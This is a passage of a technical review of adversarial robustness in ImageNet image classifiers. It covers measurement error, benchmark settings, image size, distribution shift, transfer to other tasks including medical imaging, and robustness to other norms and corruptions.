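and the true value lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one in about 95% of cases. The table gives this margin for a robust accuracy of 60%, roughly that of the best classifiers trained only on ImageNet.

| Photographs | Margin for one score | Margin for the difference between two scores, separate samples |
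|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ± 3.0 points | ± 4.3 points |
| 5,000 | ± 1.4 points | ± 1.9 points |
| 50,000 | ± 0.4 points | ± 0.6 points |

Comparisons become more precise when both classifiers face the same photographs, because a hard picture then counts against both. Suppose two classifiers take the same 5,000-image test. Both withstand the attack on 2,850 images, only A does on another 150, and only B does on another 200. A scores 60% and B scores 61%. Only the 350 images on which they differ carry any information about which is better. If b and c are the numbers of images on which only A and only B succeeds, the standard error of the difference is

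√( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n

which comes to 0.37 points here. B's lead is 1 point, give or take 0.7, so it is probably real. With separate samples the margin would have been 1.9 points, and the same lead would have meant nothing. With 1,000 shared photographs and the same proportions, the margin is 1.6 points, which is again too wide.

This calculation requires knowing which images each classifier got right, which a table of percentages doesn't show. The margin also covers only the chance involved in sampling images, not wrong labels, a weak attack or deliberately selected photographs.

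### Settings that make results incomparable

Differences in procedure can easily be larger than the sampling error. Here are three tests that all yield a number for "robustness on ImageNet".

| Test | Budget | Photographs | Errors made before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench | 4/255 | 5,000 validation images | Count against the classifier |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | 16/255 | 1,000 from the 2017 contest | Count as successes for the attack |
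| Ozbulak and colleagues | 38/255 | 19,025 validation images | Excluded if any of seven networks was wrong |

The largest of these budgets is nine and a half times the smallest. Ozbulak and colleagues chose 38/255 because they needed many transferred examples, and found that budgets of 45/255 or more led to excessive changes. Because of their smallest-change rule, many of their examples fall well below the limit. An attack with the same limit would be much cruder in a test that always uses the full budget.

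Initial errors also bias a success rate calculated from the fall in accuracy, because an attack can turn some wrong answers into right ones. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 images right, and an attack on all 100 spoils 40 of those answers but corrects three of the 20 wrong ones. Accuracy falls from 80% to 43%, which gives a success rate of 37/80, or 46%, although the attack fooled the classifier on half of the images it had right. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) measured this kind of bias for 36 models and 19 attacks. Its estimates, which used similar clean images in place of the originals, were 3.09 points too low on average. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoid the problem by attacking only the images that the classifier had right, and their formula linking clean accuracy, success rate and robust accuracy relies on this.

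When a test involves resizing, as the one by Wang and colleagues does, the result depends on whether the attack comes before or after the resizing. If an attacker perturbs the original picture and the program then shrinks it, each new pixel blends several old ones, and parts of the perturbation cancel out. A perturbation added after shrinking isn't weakened in this way. If a paper gives only the final size, readers can't tell which step came first.

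Rounding is a smaller issue, but it becomes more important as budgets shrink. Some researchers test altered images as decimal numbers, while others first save them as 8-bit files, which moves each colour value by up to half a step. That is 1/8 of a budget of 4/255, but only 1/32 of a budget of 16/255. Kurakin and colleagues avoided the issue in 2016 by moving every value one whole step at a time, and Ozbulak and colleagues also kept their altered images to whole steps.

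## Do results on ImageNet carry over to other data?

ImageNet results only partly carry over to other data. Robust classifiers mostly keep their ranking on new photographs of the same classes, but their robust accuracy falls a lot. Whether a robust network stays robust when someone adapts it to a new task depends on how much of it they retrain. Attacks developed on ImageNet often work on networks built for quite different pictures, especially if those networks started from ImageNet weights. Whether ImageNet classifiers are easy to attack because the pictures are large is also less clear than it looks.

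### Does the size of the pictures matter?

If a classifier behaves like a weighted sum, a larger picture should be easier to attack, because more small changes add up. The most an attacker with budget ε can shift such a sum is

largest shift = ε · ( |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ| )

Goodfellow and colleagues tried such an attack on logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. Their classifier told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. An attack with ε = 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised that to 99%.

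A large enough budget can do this even to small pictures, such as those in MNIST, which have only 784 values. The usual budgets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differ, and the table shows how much change each allows if every value moves by the full ε.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values per picture (n) | 3,072 | 150,528 | 49 |
| Usual L∞ budget (ε) | 8/255 | 4/255 | 0.5 |
| Largest L2 change (ε · √n) | 1.7 | 6.1 | 3.5 |
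| Sum of all the changes (ε · n) | 96 | 2,361 | 24.5 |

The ImageNet attacker can move each value only half as far but can move the whole picture 3.5 times as far in L2 distance. This doesn't make the change more visible, because the picture's own L2 size also grows with √n. For pictures of similar brightness, that size is about seven times as large on ImageNet, so the permitted change is half as big relative to the picture. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, let L2 budgets grow with √n for this reason.

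They also corrected the linear argument. Goodfellow and colleagues assumed that the average weight stays the same as the picture grows, so the shift would grow with n. But programmers give networks with more inputs smaller starting weights, to keep the sums inside them from growing with the number of inputs. A typical starting weight is proportional to 1/√n, so the sum of n of them grows only with √n. The ImageNet budget then allows a shift 3.5 times as large as the CIFAR-10 budget does, rather than 24.5 times as large.

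Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved a similar result for deep networks. Before training, the sum of the absolute slopes of the loss with respect to the pixels grows with √n, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The proof doesn't cover skip connections, so it excludes ResNets, and its assumptions about the weights no longer hold after training.

They also enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels wide to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds values but no detail. They then trained similar networks, all with the same number of weights, on each size. Clean accuracy was the same at every size, but a PGD attack with a tiny budget (0.08% of the pixel range) succeeded more often on larger pictures. The slopes grew with √n, as predicted.

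Adversarial training weakened this dependence on image size. Strong adversarial training eliminated it, but clean accuracy had begun to fall by that point. Among adversarially trained networks with the same clean accuracy, those for large images were about as vulnerable as those for small ones.

Enlarging pictures by copying pixels is a poor model of ImageNet, because larger ImageNet pictures contain more detail. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore merged similar ImageNet classes into 12 and shrank about 80,000 photographs from 256 × 256 pixels to smaller sizes. Normally trained networks were again more vulnerable at larger sizes, but adversarially trained networks combined accuracy and robustness much better on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones. Similarly, Singh and colleagues found that robust accuracy at 4/255 rose when they enlarged their test pictures.

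The linear argument has some support from ImageNet itself. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 on 10,000 validation images but let PGD change only a randomly chosen share of the values. Under the L∞ norm, the success rate depended almost entirely on one product:

ε × (share of the values the attacker may change)

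An attacker who can change half of the values by 8/255 does about as well as one who can change all of them by 4/255. A weighted sum would behave the same way, since each value the attacker controls adds a small shift. Under the L2 norm, success depends on the square root of the share of values the attacker controls, as it would for a weighted sum. Success dropped sharply only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the values.

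This experiment shows that an ordinary ResNet-50 behaves much like a weighted sum for small changes to its input. But the pictures were all the same size, so it doesn't show that a network for larger pictures must be easier to fool.

### Does their complexity matter?

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues studied what training produces. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, asked what the best possible classifier could achieve. They treat a picture as a point in a cube with one dimension per colour value, and a class as a cloud of points in that cube. Suppose a classifier assigns a class to no more than half of the cube, which is true of at least 999 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For a random picture from that class, the probability that the classifier already gets it wrong, or that some change with an L2 size of at most ε makes it wrong, is at least

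1 − U · e^(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U is the highest density of the cloud. It equals 1 if the class is spread evenly over all possible pixel patterns, and grows as the class becomes more concentrated. The proof uses the fact that, in high dimensions, if a region fills half of the cube, then the region and everything within a short distance of it fill nearly the whole cube. Almost every point outside the region therefore lies close to its boundary.

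With U = 1, an L2 change of 1 is enough for more than 99.9% of pictures, but such pictures would look like static. ImageNet's usual budget allows an L2 change of 6.1, and at that size the formula gives no guarantee once U exceeds about 10¹⁰². A class exceeds that limit even if its pictures are random except that every colour value avoids the darkest 0.2% of the range. Real photographs are far more concentrated, because neighbouring pixels tend to look alike. The theorem therefore doesn't show that adversarial examples are inevitable on ImageNet at this budget.

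Shafahi and colleagues suggest that the concentration of the data matters more than the size of the images. To separate the two, they enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones. They proved that this leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged apart from a rescaling, since doubling the picture's width doubles both the L2 change needed and the L2 norm of the picture. Ordinary classifiers were still much easier to fool on the larger digits. Adversarially trained ones closely matched the prediction, which suggests that the extra weakness came from ordinary training.

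Shafahi and colleagues then compared digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels with CIFAR-10. Both sets have ten classes and almost the same number of values per picture (3,136 and 3,072), yet attacks succeeded far more easily on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. They attributed this to the complexity of the images. Photographs of animals and vehicles vary more than digits do, so each class is less concentrated.

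This explanation is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't isolate complexity. CIFAR-10 also has colour and cluttered backgrounds, and classifiers make more mistakes on it even without an attack. Nobody knows the density U of a real image class, so we can't calculate how much of ImageNet's difficulty comes from this source. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes several attempts to estimate a dataset's best achievable robustness from how concentrated its images are.

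Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, object to the whole idea of inevitability. People recognise slightly altered photographs very well, so a robust classifier for natural images evidently exists. They prove that such a classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its pictures in a tiny part of the space, with a volume of at most

C · e^(−nε)

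where C depends on the classifier. Concentration alone is not enough, since two classes might be concentrated in the same place. If the classes are also well separated, however, a robust classifier does exist. On this account, the theorems about inevitability are correct but apply to data that is more spread out than photographs are. Pal and colleagues don't offer a general method for finding the robust classifier, and they tested their own certified defence only on MNIST.

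Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to the networks, and Shafahi and colleagues attribute it largely to the data, but their experiments are compatible. Ordinary training makes networks more vulnerable as pictures get larger, and adversarial training can remove much of that effect. The rest of the effect seems to depend on what the pictures show. We therefore can't convert a result on small pictures into an ImageNet result by adjusting for the number of pixels, which is consistent with Carlini and Wagner's warning about moving from MNIST to CIFAR-10.

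### New photographs of the same classes

The mildest change of data is a new set of photographs collected in the same way. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built one in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* and called it ImageNetV2. It has 10,000 photographs, ten for each class. They took pictures that people had uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as ImageNet's, and hired Mechanical Turk workers to check them under the original instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the 65 or so models tested barely changed.

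| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on ImageNetV2 | Rank on ImageNet | Rank on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 23 | 24 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Chance can't explain the fall, since the margin of error with 10,000 photographs is at most about one point. Another suspect was overuse of the validation images, because researchers had spent years adjusting their networks to score well on the same 50,000 pictures. If this had caused the fall, newer networks should have lost more than older ones. They lost less. Recht and colleagues fitted this line:

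new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A network with 60% accuracy on the original images loses 13.6 points on the new ones, and one with 80% loses 11.4. Accuracy most likely drops because the new photographs are slightly harder. When Recht and colleagues built a test set from only the easiest pictures they had collected, accuracy was almost the same as on the original images.

Recht and colleagues did not attack any of the networks, but robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so a drop in clean accuracy limits it. The Swin-L from the ARES project has 78.9% clean and 59.6% robust accuracy on ImageNet. If it followed the line above, its clean accuracy on ImageNetV2 would be about 67%. Even if the attack fooled it on the same share of the photographs it classified correctly, its robust accuracy would fall to about 51%.

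Attacks succeed more often when models are tested on images that differ from their training data. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked 706 models on such images, including 56 models trained on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. Running AutoAttack this many times would have taken too long, so they used MM5, a faster attack whose results differ from AutoAttack's by 0.16 points on average. The ImageNet models lost an average of 27 points of robust accuracy.

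That average covers much more than new photographs of the usual kind. Half of it comes from 15 kinds of image corruption, such as fog and blur. The other half comes from four datasets:

- ImageNetV2;
- ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of objects;
- ObjectNet, whose photographs show objects against random backgrounds and from random angles;
- ImageNet-A, whose pictures were selected because several ResNet-50s got them wrong.

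ImageNetV2 therefore makes up only one eighth of the average, and the 27 points do not estimate what happens on ordinary new photographs.

Li and colleagues also ran the full AutoAttack on a few models to check their faster attack. The next table uses those results for corruptions of medium severity. The last two columns, calculated from the averages, show how often the attack fooled a model on pictures it had classified correctly.

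| Adversarially trained network | Clean, ImageNet | Robust, ImageNet | Clean, changed data | Robust, changed data | Attack success, ImageNet | Attack success, changed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 52.9% | 25.3% | 21.4% | 7.5% | 52% | 65% |
| ResNet-50, fast training | 55.6% | 26.3% | 21.6% | 7.2% | 53% | 67% |
| ResNet-50, standard adversarial training | 64.1% | 34.7% | 27.6% | 10.5% | 46% | 62% |
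| ViT-S with convolutional stem | 72.6% | 48.1% | 39.8% | 17.5% | 34% | 56% |

On the changed data, the networks recognise fewer of the pictures, and the attack succeeds more often on the ones they do recognise. Among the pictures the ViT-S recognised, the attack succeeded on about a third of those from ImageNet and more than half of those from the changed data.

Li and colleagues conclude that the most robust models lose the most, which is true in percentage points: the ViT-S loses 30.6 points and the ResNet-18 loses 17.8. But the ViT-S started with higher robust accuracy and keeps 36% of it, compared with 30% for the ResNet-18. It is still more than twice as robust on the changed data, so the network with the better ImageNet score remains the better choice of the two for unfamiliar pictures.

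For most changes to the data, a straight line predicts a model's robust accuracy on the changed data very well from its robust accuracy on the original data. The exceptions include ImageNet-A, fog and noise. The slope can also be very shallow: with fog, a gain of ten points on ImageNet brings only about one point on the foggy version.

Li and colleagues extended these lines to a hypothetical network with 100% robust accuracy on ImageNet and estimated that it would average only 43% on the changed data. This is a long extrapolation, since no network comes close to 100%, and a new kind of training could change the slope. Most of the remedies they examined, including extra training data, heavier augmentation and larger networks, helped little or not at all. The ViT-g with 71.0% robust accuracy would be a good test of the prediction, because it learned mostly from web images rather than ImageNet's.

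### When the lead is small

An ImageNet ranking can carry over to other data across a wide range of models but not among close competitors. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, compared the clean accuracy of twelve ResNet-50s trained by self-supervised learning, meaning that they learned from ImageNet's photographs without the labels. A common version trains the network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph. Researchers then use the labels to train a single last layer that names the classes. A new self-supervised method often beats the previous one by only about one percentage point on ImageNet.

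| Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 75.1% | 61.4% | 18.9% | 19.2% |
| SwAV | 75.0% | 61.3% | 18.7% | 19.3% |
| MoCo | 74.4% | 61.1% | 24.4% | 26.1% |
| Barlow Twins | 73.2% | 59.6% | 20.2% | 21.6% |
| SimCLR | 67.5% | 52.8% | 15.1% | 15.2% |

DINO, SwAV and MoCo keep the first three places on ImageNetV2, with even smaller gaps between them. On renditions, MoCo moves up to first and DINO drops to seventh of the twelve, turning DINO's 0.7-point lead on ImageNet into a 5.5-point deficit. SimCLR, which was well behind on ImageNet, comes last on all three other datasets, so large differences carry over better than small ones.

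Ozbulak and colleagues measured only clean accuracy here. Robust accuracy may behave the same way, and the leading robust classifiers often differ by a point or less. A lead of that size on ImageNet is weak evidence about which classifier would be more robust on drawings or other pictures that look different from ImageNet's.

### Adapting a robust network to a new task

Many people who use a network trained on ImageNet don't need its 1,000 classes. They adapt it to their own task, such as identifying car models, because it has already learned to detect useful features. They can freeze the network and train only a new last layer, or fine-tune it by training all or most of its weights further on the new data.

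Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found that adversarially trained networks were less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered ImageNet pictures, but often more accurate on other classification tasks after being adapted to them. They suggest that adversarial training leads to better features. The accuracy on the new tasks was also measured on unaltered pictures, so the finding does not show that robustness survives adaptation, although it is sometimes taken to mean this. A network could become more accurate on the new task while losing all its resistance to attack.

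With a frozen network, there is good reason to expect some robustness to survive. Let h(x) be the features that the frozen layers compute, and let u and v be the new last layer's weights for the right class and for some wrong class. A perturbation δ changes the gap between the two scores by

(u − v) · ( h(x + δ) − h(x) )

Adversarial training on ImageNet has made the second factor small for ImageNet photographs. The factor may be larger for pictures that look very different, and the new layer can still reduce robustness if its weights are large. Fine-tuning on clean pictures also changes h, and the ordinary training loss does nothing to keep it stable.

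Experiments support this reasoning. *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* (2020) reports that new classifiers built on the features of a robust network inherit its robustness. Retraining the whole network can also preserve robustness, but the paper did this with special methods that keep the network's features close to the original ones. Transferring robustness avoids repeating adversarial training on the new data.

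Anyone adapting a robust network should test the adapted version with adversarial attacks rather than rely on the original's ImageNet score. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) distinguishes robustness to adversarial examples from robustness to a change of setting, in which the same object appears against a new background or as a sketch.

Tasks other than classification, such as segmentation (labelling every pixel) and detection (drawing boxes around objects), need more than a new last layer. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compares seven self-supervised ResNet-50s and one trained with labels on all of these tasks. The researchers froze each network, trained the added parts and attacked the result. The table gives scores before and after the attacks for six of the eight networks. The "other classification"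 column is an average over datasets of aircraft, cars, flowers, food and other subjects.

| Training method | ImageNet | Other classification | Segmentation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 74.6 → 40.5 | 80.5 → 40.3 | 76.2 → 19.9 | 87.3 → 18.5 |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2 → 36.5 | 80.3 → 37.8 | 76.9 → 20.5 | 88.4 → 21.9 |
| DINO | 75.3 → 34.2 | 80.7 → 35.6 | 77.0 → 18.9 | 87.6 → 22.0 |
| SwAV | 75.3 → 32.6 | 79.2 → 32.4 | 76.5 → 19.2 | 86.6 → 20.5 |
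| SimCLR | 68.9 → 32.1 | 73.1 → 33.0 | 75.6 → 19.3 | 87.7 → 13.1 |
| With labels | 76.1 → 34.5 | 74.6 → 31.2 | 74.2 → 16.5 | 86.1 → 18.0 |

Results can be compared only within a column, because each kind of task has its own attacks and measure of success. MoCo v3 is the most robust in both classification columns. On segmentation, the self-supervised networks are nearly level, and on detection MoCo v3 falls behind Barlow Twins, DINO and SwAV. SimCLR does clearly worse on detection than the network trained with labels. An advantage on ImageNet therefore carried over to other classification tasks but not reliably to detection. Çağatan and colleagues suggest that the parts added for segmentation and detection may affect the results more than the frozen network's robustness does. Fine-tuning also considerably reduced the differences in classification.

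The paper states at one point that self-supervised networks are consistently more robust than supervised ones on ImageNet, but its averages don't quite support this. Under attack, DINO, SwAV and SimCLR all score slightly lower than the supervised network, and SwAV also loses a larger share of its original accuracy.

More importantly, none of these networks had undergone adversarial training, and none is robust in the sense of RobustBench. The scores after the attacks are averages that include fairly weak ones, such as universal perturbations, which add the same pattern to every image. That is why the network trained with labels still gets 34.5% on ImageNet, although a strong white-box attack brings an ordinary ResNet-50 close to zero. The results are a reason to doubt that robustness carries over from classification to detection, but a direct test would have to start from an adversarially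 trained network.

### Attacks on networks for other kinds of pictures

An attacker can fool ImageNet classifiers without having any pictures like the ones they were trained on. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) trained a generator, a network that turns any picture into an adversarial example in a single pass, on paintings, cartoons or medical images. They then used it to alter ImageNet photographs. With a budget of 10/255, the altered photographs fooled ImageNet classifiers up to about 99% of the time.

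The pictures came from another domain, but the generator learned to fool classifiers trained on ImageNet. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can do without ImageNet's photographs, though they may still need networks trained on them. The 99% is the best case, and success varies with the surrogate and the victim.

*Beyond ImageNet Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tests transfer from ImageNet to other data, which matters more for the value of ImageNet as a testbed. The attacker has only ImageNet photographs and a network trained on them, and knows nothing about the victim's task. Because the victim's classes are unknown, the attacker can't train a generator to raise the loss for the right class. The generator instead learns to make the features in one of the ImageNet network's intermediate layers as unlike those of the source image as possible. Such layers respond to edges,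 textures and simple shapes, which are useful for recognising almost anything.

This attack beat the best earlier methods by up to about 8 percentage points on average on coarse tasks such as CIFAR-10, and by up to about 26 points on fine-grained ones, such as telling bird species or car models apart. The gain may be larger on fine-grained tasks because people usually build those classifiers by fine-tuning ImageNet networks, so the victim model may still share many features with the attacker's surrogate.

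Medical imaging offers a better test of that explanation, because researchers there have compared networks that started from ImageNet weights with networks that started from random ones. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo et al., 2021) made this comparison on eye, radiology and pathology images, attacking one medical network with examples built on another. Attacks could transfer much better when both networks started from ImageNet weights, even if their designs differed. The effect was largest where ImageNet weights had most improved the medical networks' performance.

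A hospital that starts from ImageNet weights therefore faces a trade-off, because the weights help most when medical images are scarce, which also seems to be when they help an attacker most. Bortsova and colleagues found that the attack worked considerably less well when the surrogate and victim networks had learned from different medical images, and even less well when the networks also differed in design. This gives a hospital some protection, since an attacker who knows that its network started from ImageNet weights still lacks its images.

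In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) computed universal perturbations using only ordinary photographs, then added them to medical images. The perturbations fooled medical networks that had started from ImageNet weights much more often than random noise did. Networks that had started from random weights were harder to fool but not immune, so shared weights explain only part of the effect.

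### Weaknesses carry over more easily than robustness

Attacks developed on ImageNet can fool bird and medical classifiers, while robust accuracy drops even on changed pictures of ImageNet's own classes. This may be because an attack needs only one weakness common to both networks, which can come from shared starting weights, while a defence has to work on every picture, including kinds missing from its training data. The comparison is rough, because the attack studies mostly used undefended classifiers and allowed perturbations larger than 4/255.

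The most informative missing experiment would be to train a medical classifier starting from adversarially trained ImageNet weights, then repeat the attacks by Bortsova and colleagues and by Minagi and colleagues. If the attacks failed, robustness on ImageNet would be useful well beyond ImageNet. If they succeeded, developers would have to repeat adversarial training on their own images, and they often have too few. Researchers should also test the same networks with an adaptive white-box attack.

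## Does resisting small pixel changes imply any wider robustness?

Resisting small pixel changes brings some wider robustness, but less than one would expect from the scores against those changes. Networks trained only against L∞ attacks also withstand many attacks limited by other norms and some visible distortions. However, they can become worse at recognising objects in fog, and they often classify unusual pictures differently from people. The tests below all use ImageNet's classes or a subset of them, but change the pictures in different ways.

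### Other norms

The mildest departure from the usual test keeps the changes small but measures them differently. Besides L2, researchers use the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes:

‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|

Singh and colleagues tested classifiers trained only against L∞ attacks, using budgets of 4/255 for L∞, 2 for L2 and 75 for L1, with colour values between 0 and 1. An attacker who spread an L2 change of 2 evenly over all 150,528 values would move each by only 1.3 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, which is within the L∞ limit of 4 steps. L2 and L1 attacks exceed that limit only if they concentrate the change on fewer values. For example, they could move 1,000 values by 16 steps each under L2 or 19 under L1.

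The table combines AutoAttack results from Singh and colleagues and results from Wang and colleagues, who trained the ViT-g on images from the web. "Stem" means the short stack of filters that replaces a network's first layer.

| Classifier, trained against L∞ only | L∞, 4/255 | L2, 2 | L1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 35.5% | 18.2% | 3.9% |
| ViT-S | 36.6% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
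| ConvNeXt-T with stem | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B with stem | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| ViT-B with stem | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |
| ViT-g | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

An L∞ ranking is a poor guide to the L2 and L1 rankings when the networks differ in design. The ResNet-50 and the ViT-S from the same earlier study are only one point apart under L∞, but the ViT-S has more than twice the ResNet-50's accuracy under L2 and more than five times its accuracy under L1. The stem adds about one point to ConvNeXt-T's L∞ accuracy and ten to its L2 accuracy. ConvNeXt-B beats ViT-B under L∞ but is clearly less accurate under L2 and L1.

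A change to training can help under one norm and hurt under the others. When Singh and colleagues added heavy augmentation to a ConvNeXt-T without the stem, its L∞ score rose by 4.9 points, but its L2 score fell by 4.3 and its L1 score by 4.0. With the stem, all three scores rose. Singh and colleagues leave open why the stem helps so much.

The ViT-g has the best published scores under all three norms among L∞-trained classifiers, but picture size probably contributes to its lead under L2 and L1. Its training ended with pictures 336 pixels wide instead of 224. Wang and colleagues list a ConvNeXt-L whose L2 score rises from 47.0% to 56.2%, and L1 score from 22.2% to 33.8%, just from testing it on 320-pixel pictures. A larger picture has more values, so a fixed L2 budget allows less change per value. Keeping the change per value constant at 336 pixels would require an L2 budget of 3 instead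 of 2. Singh and colleagues found that the L2 gain from larger pictures nearly disappears when the budget grows to match. The ViT-g still beats the ConvNeXt-L tested at 320 pixels by 14 points under L2 and 13 under L1, so picture size can't explain most of its lead over that network.

### Attacks the network never trained on

Attackers can also warp a picture, cover parts of it or add artificial snow. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of attacks that defences must not be trained on. The first version has six: an L1 attack, Elastic (which warps the picture), JPEG (which alters the picture's compressed form), Fog, Snow and Gabor (which overlays a striped noise pattern). The distortion in each attack is optimised to fool the network under attack. In the Snow attack, for example, this means adjusting the brightness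 of the flakes and the direction in which they fall.

Six per cent accuracy might be dismal against one attack and respectable against another, so Kang and colleagues compare each network with the best they could achieve by training against the attack itself:

score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at six distortion sizes) / (sum of the best accuracies from training against that attack)

They trained ResNet-50s on 100 of ImageNet's classes. The table shows what happened as they raised the L∞ budget used in training.

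| L∞ budget in training | Clean accuracy | Score against L∞ | Mean score, six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Both scores rise up to a budget of 4/255. Between 8/255 and 16/255, the network gets better at resisting L∞ attacks but worse at resisting the rest, which an L∞ test alone would not show. Kang and colleagues conclude that training at large budgets fits the network to L∞ distortions and makes it less robust to others. The last column peaks at 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget, so this objection is stronger against the older 16/255 defences than against today's. Even at the peak, the network achieves only 42% of what training against each attack would.

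Training against L2 attacks worked better, with a mean score of up to 50.7. Training against both L∞ and L2 attacks reached 50.9 but took twice as much computation. AugMix, which mixes random alterations of each training picture and uses no adversarial examples, raised an ordinary ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rewrote *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* in 2023, extending the benchmark to all 1,000 classes and to eight main attacks. They kept Elastic, JPEG, Snow and Gabor, and added Wood (rings like wood grain), Glitch (shifted colour bars), Kaleidoscope (coloured polygons) and Pixel (coarse blocks). The new overall score is plain average accuracy. They also ran a study to check whether people could still recognise what the distorted pictures showed.

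| Classifier | Clean | L∞, 4/255 | Average, eight unseen attacks | JPEG | Elastic | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained against L∞ (8/255) | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 11.8% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, trained against L2 (5) | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 11.9% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B, trained against L∞ (4/255) | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 39.0% | 23.8% | 2.5% |
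| ViT-B, trained against L∞ (4/255) | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 52.6% | 26.3% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-L, ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 39.1% | 16.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L, ordinary | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.3% | 42.6% | 46.2% |

Adversarial training clearly helps the ResNet-50s, the three networks that give the cleanest comparison. But DINOv2, a self-supervised network without adversarial training, has the best average, and the ordinary ConvNeXt-V2-L comes close to the robust ConvNeXt-B despite having no L∞ robustness. Adversarial training helps most against JPEG, which spreads fine changes across the picture much as an L∞ attack does. The large ordinary networks do better against warping and coloured polygons, perhaps because they recognise objects better to begin with.

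DINOv2's figures may be unreliable. An ordinary network's accuracy normally falls to about zero under L∞ attacks at 4/255, but the paper reports 15.3% for DINOv2 in one table and 27.7% in another. The attack may have been too weak for this network. The eight unseen attacks also rely on PGD, so DINOv2's average against them could be too high for the same reason.

### Noise, fog and hard photographs

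Most changes to photographs are not made by an attacker. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of computer-generated corruption to the validation images, each at five levels of severity. There are four groups: noise, blur, weather (such as fog and frost) and digital effects (such as low contrast and JPEG compression). The corruptions do not depend on the network being tested, so the benchmark measures accuracy in typical bad conditions, not in the worst case. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered natural photographs that ResNet-50s misclassified.

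*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that ordinary L∞ adversarial training can strongly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, especially on fog and low contrast. Ford and colleagues saw the same weakness on severe fog and contrast corruptions after both adversarial training and training on images with random noise.

This may be because fog and low contrast shrink the differences between neighbouring pixels. Suppose the edge of a dog's ear is 40 steps brighter than the background. At a tenth of the contrast, the difference is four steps, and an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 4/255 could erase it. A network trained to withstand such an attacker has learned not to rely on edges that faint, but in fog those may be the only edges in the image.

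*On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reported a more favourable result, with adversarial training raising a ResNet-18's average accuracy on the corruptions when the researchers searched for the best perturbation budget. They used 100 ImageNet classes because searching on all 1,000 would have taken too much computation. The choice of budget could explain much of the disagreement, since a small one might teach a network to ignore noise but not faint edges. Average accuracy over 15 corruptions can also rise while accuracy in fog falls.

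Two papers that report "ImageNet-C accuracy" may also have used tests of different difficulty. Ford and colleagues found that the published ImageNet-C files are considerably harder than the same corruptions applied directly in memory, because saving the corrupted images as JPEGs alters them a second time.

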